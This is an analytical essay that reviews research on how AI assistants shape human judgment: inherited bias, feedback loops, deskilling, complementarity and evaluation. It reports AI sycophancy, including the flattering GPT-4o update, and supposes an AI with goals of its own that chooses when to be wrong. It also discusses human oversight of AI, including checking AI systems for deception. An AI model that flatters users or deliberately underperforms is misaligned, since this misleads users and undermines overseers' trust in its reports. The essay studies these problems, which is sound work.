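There is less evidence on whether people take AI's contributions as their own than the theories suggest. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited an AI-written one by up to 30 words, picked one from three AI-written versions, and received one with no choice. The AI was GPT-3, an early language model. Half the participants got text from a version trained on their own writing, and the other half only believed they did.

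Participants then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. They mostly said the AI-written postcards should belong to the AI, even when they had edited them, and training the model on their own writing made no detectable difference. But when they posted the cards on a website with a blank space for the author, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI for each kind of AI-written card.

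In a second study, 96 people received two AI-written postcards. They were told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. This time they chose the authors from a menu, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha.

The ghostwriter effect is evidence against the claim that people incorporate AI's output below the level of reflection, although Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite it as direct evidence for that claim. The participants signed texts that they thought belonged to the AI, as people do when they use a ghostwriter. One who wanted AI's help to be disclosed said that hiding it "feels a bit like cheating". The higher rate of credit in the second study also suggests that how people sign a text depends heavily on the form they fill in. Still, postcards about an imaginary trip can't show how someone feels about an assistant after a year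 of daily use.

### Bias that outlasts the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI can change people's own judgment. Participants played doctors looking for an invented disease. They had to say whether dark or light cells were more common in each tissue sample, which was shown as a grid. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the samples. It labelled 50 of the 60 correctly but mislabelled all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

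In one experiment, 199 people judged the 60 samples and then another 25 without help. On the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, people made these errors:

| | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| Never had the AI | 6% | 5% |

In a further experiment with 197 people, those who began with the AI made errors on 37% of these samples while it was on and 33% after it was removed. Practising alone first didn't protect the others, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was turned on.

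Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The second explanation fits better with how people judged samples that were exactly half dark and half light. Those who had used the AI leaned further toward its bias, although it had never labelled such a sample for them.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues consider Vicente and Matute's study a direct test of colonization, because the bias persisted after the AI was removed. But this persistence is poor evidence that the AI was part of anyone's mind. If Otto loses his notebook, he loses the address, which is why someone might say that his memory was in the notebook. The study's participants were still biased without the AI, so by then the bias was in their heads. A textbook with a systematic mistake could also leave its readers with a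 lasting bias.

The experiments had no group that received the same bad advice from a person, so they can't show that people take in AI's advice differently from human advice. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite other research by Glickman and Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did. That would make AI an unusually powerful influence on people, but not part of their minds.

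The influence also wasn't entirely hidden. In the experiment with 199 people, 58% of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, though they may not have noticed that they were picking up its bias. Vicente and Matute write of long-term influence, but they tested people in the same session, so their results don't show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day.

In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings help. While the AI was on, students who had been told that it was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the misleading samples. The error rate was 20% for students told that it was right 80% of the time and 29% for those told nothing. A more general warning about AI errors also helped in a second experiment.

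In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same general warning made little difference while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, error rates were 15% for people who had received the warning, 24% for people who had used the AI without the warning, and 6% for people who had never used the AI. The difference between the first two groups could have been due to chance. The benefit of warnings is therefore uncertain, but when they worked, they did so by reminding people that the AI was a separate source that could be wrong. Telling people that AI is part of them might do the opposite, though these experiments didn't test that.

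### What co-regulation needs

The case for co-regulation depends on AI having a lasting influence on how people judge, but not on AI being part of the self. If the officer can absorb the assistant's bias, that is reason enough to design the assistant with her habits in mind. Gutoreva and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that AI's functional integration into thinking warrants co-regulation whatever the AI is like inside.

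The stronger claim would also be hard for them to establish. In their scheme, the extended mind corresponds to AI as a tool, the first of three stages, so passing all of Otto's tests would not bring an assistant to the last stage. They also acknowledge that their idea of the self comes mainly from Western traditions, and that other cultures may draw its boundary differently. It would be odd if the right way to make an assistant safe depended on which view of the self its user grew up with.

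Whether the officer *treats* the assistant's output as her own thought does matter for safety, because she will probably check it less if she does. Researchers can investigate this by asking her where an idea came from and comparing her answer with the record, without having to decide whether she is right to treat the output that way.

Treating the assistant as literally part of the officer would matter most when someone wanted to change it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) concludes that tools which are parts of a person's mind are parts of the person, in the same sense as her brain or her ear. Retraining the assistant to remove a harmful bias would then seem like operating on the officer, and she might have grounds to refuse. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* defends the more moderate position that disrupting a system people reason with requires a justification proportionate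 to what the disruption cuts off, even if the system only supports their thinking. On that view, the developer can still remove the bias, but should warn the officer and help her adjust.

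## Do the failures arise in the interaction, and can changes to the model fix them?

If the developer removed a bias from the officer's assistant, the officer might still have the bias herself. Where a failure comes from and where someone can best fix it are therefore separate questions. Gutoreva and colleagues tend to treat them as one, since they place misalignment in the human-AI system as a whole and conclude that the remedy belongs there too.

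A failure arises in the interaction when it depends on both what the AI does and what the person does. The charity funded the wrong project because the summary left out an evaluation and because the officer had stopped opening the sources. Correcting either fault would have prevented the mistake that day, so researchers can't tell which side to repair just from knowing that the failure arose in the interaction. They have to change each side separately and compare the results.

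### How a small bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came close to doing this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and said whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

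Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". The same kind of network was 96% accurate when trained on correct labels, so its design wasn't the problem. The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. In an extreme version, Glickman and Sharot used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and the network then labelled every set "more sad". Training for accuracy led to this result because, when the faces give no clue to the label, always choosing the more common label is right 53% of the time, whereas mixing the two labels in proportion is right only about 50% of the time.

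A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had picked up the bias and weren't just copying.

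For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, choosing "more sad" 55% of the time. When another 50 people worked with the second group's answers, their judgment didn't drift.

The comparison is less clean than it looks, because the network's answers were more biased than the people's. Glickman and Sharot dealt with part of this problem by misleading two further groups about whose answers they were seeing. In percentage points, "more sad" answers rose above each group's own starting level by:

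| | Told the answers came from an AI | Told the answers came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from the AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Answers came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Both the AI's answers and participants' belief that they were working with an AI contributed to the rise. Replacing the answers with less biased ones cut it from 6.4 points to 2.5, even though participants still believed they were working with an AI. Changing only that belief cut it to 3.9. The effect of the belief took time to appear, whereas the effect of the answers was clear in the average over the whole session.

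These groups also provide some evidence against an objection from Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who expect people to defer to a confident human adviser just as they defer to AI. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it 33% of the time if they thought it came from an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it came from another participant. This evidence is limited because another participant has much less authority than an adviser such as a doctor.

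A second experiment gives more support to fixing the model. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what share of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. Each person worked with three simple algorithms: one was always correct, one was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The task and the screen were the same each time, so a better algorithm was enough to improve people's estimates instead of making them worse.

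The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were about equally large. People who can't tell how much an algorithm is changing their judgment are not well placed to regulate the relationship by themselves.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. They then had 100 people choose the likeliest financial manager from six faces, before and after seeing a selection of these pictures. People picked a white man 32% of the time before and 38% of the time after. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Nothing passed back from the viewers to the image generator, so this was influence without much interaction. An advertising campaign with the same pictures might have had the same effect.

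None of these experiments ran a full feedback loop more than once. Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the face network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The experiments also don't show how long the bias lasts.

### When people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave changed the AI's accuracy more directly. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

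Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and it sounded confident in both cases.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The other 238 opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80%. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

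Shaw and Nave interpret this as cognitive surrender. Some of it may have been reasonable trust, since ChatGPT is usually right about short puzzles and participants had no warning that this version would mislead them. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their figures measure how often people followed bad advice, not how much thought went into each decision.

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. A 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. But there was no clear sign that the limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

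In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The experiment therefore changed the model's accuracy and the conditions of use at the same time. With the chatbot available, people solved this share of the puzzles:

| | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 30.7% | 68.5% |
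| Payment and feedback | 45.5% | 81.0% |

Payment and feedback led people to reject 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. This raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, whereas correcting the chatbot's answers raised accuracy by about 38 points.

The second figure overstates what improving the model can achieve, because no developer can supply a model that is always right. A fairer comparison is how much the model would have to improve to match the effect of payment and feedback. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people averaged 49.6% without payment and feedback and 63.3% with them. Improving the chatbot alone would reach 63.3% only if its error rate fell from 50% to about 14%, since 0.86 × 68.5 + 0.14 × 30.7 is about 63. This assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way, but they would probably check it less.

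People given payment and feedback did better overall, but they still lost a lot of accuracy by listening to the chatbot when it was wrong. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and this group got it right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. Relative to working alone, a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points and the others' by about 12.

The grants officer would find it hard to get the same help. These participants found out after every answer whether they were right, while she may not learn that a project failed until three years later, if at all. Shaw and Nave also tested people in a single session, and they say longer studies need to examine how reliance changes with experience.

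### Losing a skill to a system that works

With deskilling, the model may have no fault to repair. The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

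The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

This comparison wasn't randomized. The centres assigned AI by date, which allows a comparison of examinations with and without AI, but all the doctors were exposed to AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would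 raise it. The adjustment accounts for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences.

A study like this can show that unaided detection fell after centres began using AI, but showing that AI caused the fall requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. If detection had also fallen from 28% to 25% at similar centres without AI over the same months, AI could explain only about half of the drop. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

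Mori also worked on one of those studies, which found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

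| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues hoped that the AI would teach doctors to see more, so that the benefit would last after it was removed. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it and seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but this lasting gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

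The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling without refuting it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with either a fall, to as low as about 23%, or a rise, to as high as about 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage. All the doctors went through the stages in the same order, so this study, too, can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. The two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths.

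If the Polish loss is real, it is a difficult case for the model-centred view. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so the technology was working. A more accurate detector might lead doctors to rely on it more. But the result also raises doubts about one obvious change to the interaction, having people practise without AI. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell.

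### Agreement that looks like evidence

The hardest case for a purely model-centred view is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. To identify it, a tester needs to know what the user already believed as well as what the system said, because "Yes, you're right" is a good answer only if the user is right.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that a project works. She asks her assistant, which she believes is right 80% of the time, and it agrees with her. If its answer were independent evidence, she should multiply her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which would raise them from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86%. If she asks again in different words and treats the new answer as independent too, she reaches 96%. But a sycophantic assistant would have agreed with her whether or not the project works, so its answers are not evidence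 and she should have stayed at 60%.

The user's overconfidence depends on both the assistant agreeing too easily and her treating its agreement as evidence. It can grow in a longer conversation, because she states her view more firmly each time and the assistant then has a stronger view to agree with.

Dohnány and colleagues describe a more dangerous version, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. They argue that the chatbot's tendencies and the person's biases reinforce each other, so the chatbot's limitations alone can't explain the psychological risks of using it. In vulnerable people, this can strengthen harmful beliefs, deepen the feeling of a relationship with the chatbot and increase isolation from others. In extreme cases, they think it can bring on or maintain symptoms of psychiatric illness. This is a framework, not an experiment, so it can't show how often such spirals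 occur or how much the chatbot contributes to them.

Experimental evidence supports a milder effect. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that sycophantic answers were common across leading AI models. Such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

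The most troublesome part is that people like flattery, so their satisfaction doesn't show that nothing is wrong. In Maccoby's families, the parents watch where the child is heading. Here the user may be content with the direction and the model may go along with it, so someone outside the conversation has to notice the problem. The review treats sycophancy as a psychosocial safety concern rather than a technical alignment problem, but it can be both, because the harm is psychological and social while much of the cause may be in how developers train the model.

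### What the GPT-4o rollback showed

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally tested this on a large scale when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model.

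The failure therefore arose partly in a loop between the developer and its users as a group. People approved of agreeable answers, and training on their approval made the answers more agreeable. But OpenAI made the repair alone, by restoring an earlier version of the model. This reduced the excessive flattery for everyone without requiring users to learn new habits, and it worked within days, faster than any user education programme could have.

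This is the best reply to the claim that a failure arising in the interaction must be fixed in the interaction. As with the howling loudspeaker, changing one part of the loop was enough. The developer can also detect sycophancy without studying real users, by having simulated users with opposing views ask the same question and checking whether the answer changes to match each user's opinion.

Later measurements suggest that retraining can also reduce the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. These figures cover only the model's replies, so they don't show how users' beliefs or habits changed.

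The rollback also did not undo the effects the flattering version had already had. If that version had persuaded the officer that a weak project was excellent, restoring the old model would not have changed her mind unless she raised the question again, and she had no particular reason to. Some users also wanted the old behaviour back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, enough of them objected that OpenAI soon made the older model available again to paying subscribers. A developer that changes only the model still depends on users not leaving for a more flattering competitor.

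### What tests of the model alone miss

OpenAI's tests before the April release are an example of a more general problem. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that test results for a model don't justify claims about how well a product built on it is aligned. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as:

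*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

Here *M* is the trained model. *S* is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory, tools and screen design. *C* is the context, including who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. Anyone who tests *M* alone must assume something about *S* and *C* to work out *B*.

They imagine two hospitals that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model. The other has the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. The second system may decline to give a definite answer where the first answers quickly, although the models are identical.

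Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with an audit of 16 well-known tests of AI models. Two trained coders scored each test on eight aspects of interaction. None of the tests measured whether an AI helps its user check an answer, for example by citing evidence or pointing out what is uncertain. Only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the AI reaches its answer. The coders agreed closely, but the eight aspects come mainly from research on human-computer interaction. The researchers accept that other priorities would produce a different audit. Developers may also run tests that they don't publish.

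Their second study is more informative about whether the failures can be fixed. They combined three models with four kinds of scaffolding, from a plain chatbot to explicit instructions to help the user verify the answer. Coders who didn't know which scaffolding each transcript used then scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for help with verification. With the verification instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with all four kinds. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored highest as a plain chatbot.

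A developer who tested only the models would have missed how helpful Claude could become with better instructions. The same instructions produced no measurable improvement in GPT-4o, so a better interaction design may not work until someone has also chosen or trained a suitable model.

The study has two important limits. It scored what the models wrote, not what people did with it, and the officer might ignore even a perfect list of things to check. The scaffolding was also a set of instructions to the AI, which is still a change on the machine's side. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a strong case for testing more than the model, but that doesn't mean the person has to change.

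Testing the product with real people isn't enough either if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI did try its April update on users, and they seemed to like it. The result might have been different if OpenAI had tested whether users became more accurate or merely more certain.

### An experiment that would settle it

Each existing experiment provides part of the answer. Glickman and Sharot varied the answers and what people believed about their source, Shaw and Nave varied accuracy and incentives, and Vishwarupe and colleagues varied models and instructions. The field still lacks a study that changes both the model and the way people work with it, then tracks how well those people judge without AI over several months.

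Researchers could randomly assign grants officers to five groups. Four groups would use an assistant, each with a different combination of model and way of working. The model would be either the standard one or one retrained to be more accurate and less sycophantic, and officers would either work as usual or be asked for their own view first. The fifth group would have no assistant. All officers would assess applications with known flaws without help at the start, after six months, and some time after the assistants were removed.

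If officers who used the retrained model and worked in the usual way kept their unaided judgment as well as the group with no assistant, the model-centred view would be right about this kind of failure. If their unaided judgment declined as much as it did with the standard model, retraining would not be enough, however good the summaries became. Co-regulation would have its most distinctive support if the two changes together protected judgment by more than the sum of their separate effects. Designers would then have to develop the model and the way of working together.

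Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 examinations in each of two groups. Detecting an extra benefit of six percentage points from combining two changes would take roughly 6,600 examinations, split evenly among four groups. Researchers would also have to randomize doctors rather than patients, because the study is about doctors' skill. Since results from the same doctor resemble one another, they would need even more examinations than these estimates, and many more doctors than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway.

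## What people contribute when AI is stronger or acts alone

Co-regulation assumes that the person can still correct the AI system. People may lose that ability through lack of practice, but the assumption can also fail if the AI becomes better than they are at the task. Suppose the grants officer keeps all her skill, but the assistant becomes better than she is at judging applications. Her corrections could then make the charity's decisions worse.

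### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

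On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, was not the usual result. The average conceals large differences:

| Type of comparison | Together, compared with the better of the two alone |
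|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row should worry advocates of co-regulation most, because it will describe more tasks as AI improves.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, little better than chance. Together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would matter a great deal because people made the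 final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

Gutoreva and colleagues cite this meta-analysis for the claim that a combination outperforms either partner when designers give each the tasks it does best. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that approach, but they didn't show that it works. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

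Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the result might have been out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

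The second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, because the other experiments never tested the AI by itself, so more than nine in ten of the comparisons can't show whether the person was needed. The new analysis gives some support to Gutoreva and colleagues, since results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But that pattern is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their estimates don't cover long-term outcomes such as whether people keep their skills.

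### Knowing when the AI is wrong

Some arithmetic shows why adding a person can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right about 90% of applications and the officer about 70%, and that their errors are independent, so an application that misleads one is no more likely to mislead the other. Both will be wrong about 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of applications. If someone always knew which of them to believe when they disagreed, the charity would be right 97% of the time.

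But if the officer replaces the assistant's answer with her own in a random 20% of cases, the charity will be right only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time, compared with 90% if it used the assistant alone. The hotel result looks similar, since people would have scored the same 69% by substituting their own answers for the AI's in a random 22% of cases.

Now suppose the assistant improves to 99%. The ceiling rises to 99.7%, so the most the officer can add falls from 7 percentage points to 0.7. Her margin for error shrinks too. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* is the share of its right answers that she spoils, then:

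accuracy together = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

In 1,000 applications, the 90% assistant makes 100 errors. If the officer corrects 70 of them, she helps as long as she overturns fewer than 70 of the 900 right answers, or about one in 13. The 99% assistant makes only 10 errors. If she corrects seven, she helps only if she overturns fewer than seven of the 990 right answers, or about one in 141. Few people are that careful about when to disagree. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge this condition when they write that AI improves productivity only if workers can still tell where it helps and where it falls short.

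This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose holding up a good payment for a day costs the charity $50, and letting a fraudulent one through costs $50,000. The officer could then hold up 1,000 good payments for every fraud she stopped and still break even. So it may be worth giving someone the power to stop payments even if she would do a poor job of deciding every application.

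An average accuracy score also doesn't distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. An AI system with goals of its own could be right 99% of the time and choose when to be wrong. If the officer caught it doing that, she would have learned something much more important than the right answer to one application, but the score would count only the corrected answer.

### Complementarity as a target for safety work

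Developers face the same problem when they ask people to check AI systems. Shi and colleagues propose that developers explicitly design for complementarity in this work, and judge it by how much better the human and AI do together than the better of the two does alone. They tested the idea on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, which included tasks such as recognizing deception by an AI model and spotting unsafe plans. They recruited 416 people online and, for each question, usually took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer.

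People were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored 78.0%, well above either alone. If people's and Sonnet's errors had been independent, that score would have been about 87%.

The best evidence for keeping people involved is that they make different mistakes from AI. On questions set aside for testing, always picking the better answer between people's and one model's would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%, depending on the model. Doing the same with Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored only 74.9%, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions. So a person can be a useful check even when a second AI system would be more accurate than the person.

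Shi and colleagues then tried to help people with AI in two ways. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller parts and filled in those it was confident about. Neither did much to overall accuracy, but both made people worse at the questions where they were needed:

| | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
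|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet's errors), 36.2% (Gemini's errors) |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller parts prepared by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The help made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong, much as people followed the faulty chatbot in the puzzle experiments. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one, doing so only 11% of the time in the dataset on lying models. Shi and colleagues treat the differences between the groups as observational, so this isn't a clean experiment, but both kinds of help showed the same pattern.

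They also tried leaving people alone and using software to choose between the human answer and the model's. Across 260 set-ups, this scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source, even when they picked the best rule for each set-up by looking at the test results. The software lacked a reliable signal of which answer was right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters picked out the right one only 64% of the time.

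These results apply to tasks on which AI still has room to improve. Shi and colleagues chose datasets that had reliable answers and on which a model scored under 70% in screening, and they rejected others because AI was already close to perfect. Their 12.7% figure therefore doesn't show how often people could correct AI in general, and they say their experiments can't establish what will happen with superhuman systems. The human raters weren't specialists, so experts might have had more to add or been harder to sway.

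### Judging research

People were still better than AI models at judging proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Most models did about as well as guessing.

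To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. This selection was necessary because agreement was just 53% before discussion and filtering. After discussion, it was 68% for the strongly confident judgments, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further.

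The human lead of 77% to 60% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers both set the standard and tried to meet it, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. An AI system with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

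Some of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 already reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

People lose their lead over AI when an experiment can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. Each contestant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so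 it could reach in 10 hours of computing a result that took the expert 23. It did this at about a thirtieth of the cost.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, checkable results, and they point out that this may exaggerate how much research AI can take over. People still do better at work that is harder to measure. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts judging blind rated AI research proposals below papers that researchers published in 2026, and the gap was widest for expected success. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, since published papers come from ideas that worked out well enough to publish. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard for an employee on real tasks at the research organization Epoch AI.

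People seem to contribute most where results are slow, disputed or hard to measure. This is somewhat encouraging for co-regulation, because much safety work is like this. But on these tasks it is also hardest to show that a person's correction was right. The officer may judge better than her assistant which project will matter in ten years, but neither she nor the charity can prove it this week.

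### Speed and number

In all these comparisons, the person has time to look at each answer, but agents often act before anyone can check their work. Anthropic has built AI agents that look for ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models. An agent reads the literature, proposes a method, trains a model for about 30 minutes, checks the score and tries again. In an eight-hour night, it could train up to 16 models before a researcher saw any of them.

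Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* considers this work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by fallible people. It cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment would let errors through. People then contribute by choosing the benchmark instead of checking each result. Their choice still matters because, as the paper acknowledges, such benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

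Another solution is for the agent to ask its user questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can do this while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This uses the person's limited time well, but the model decides which decisions are consequential, so the user mostly sees problems the model has already recognized.

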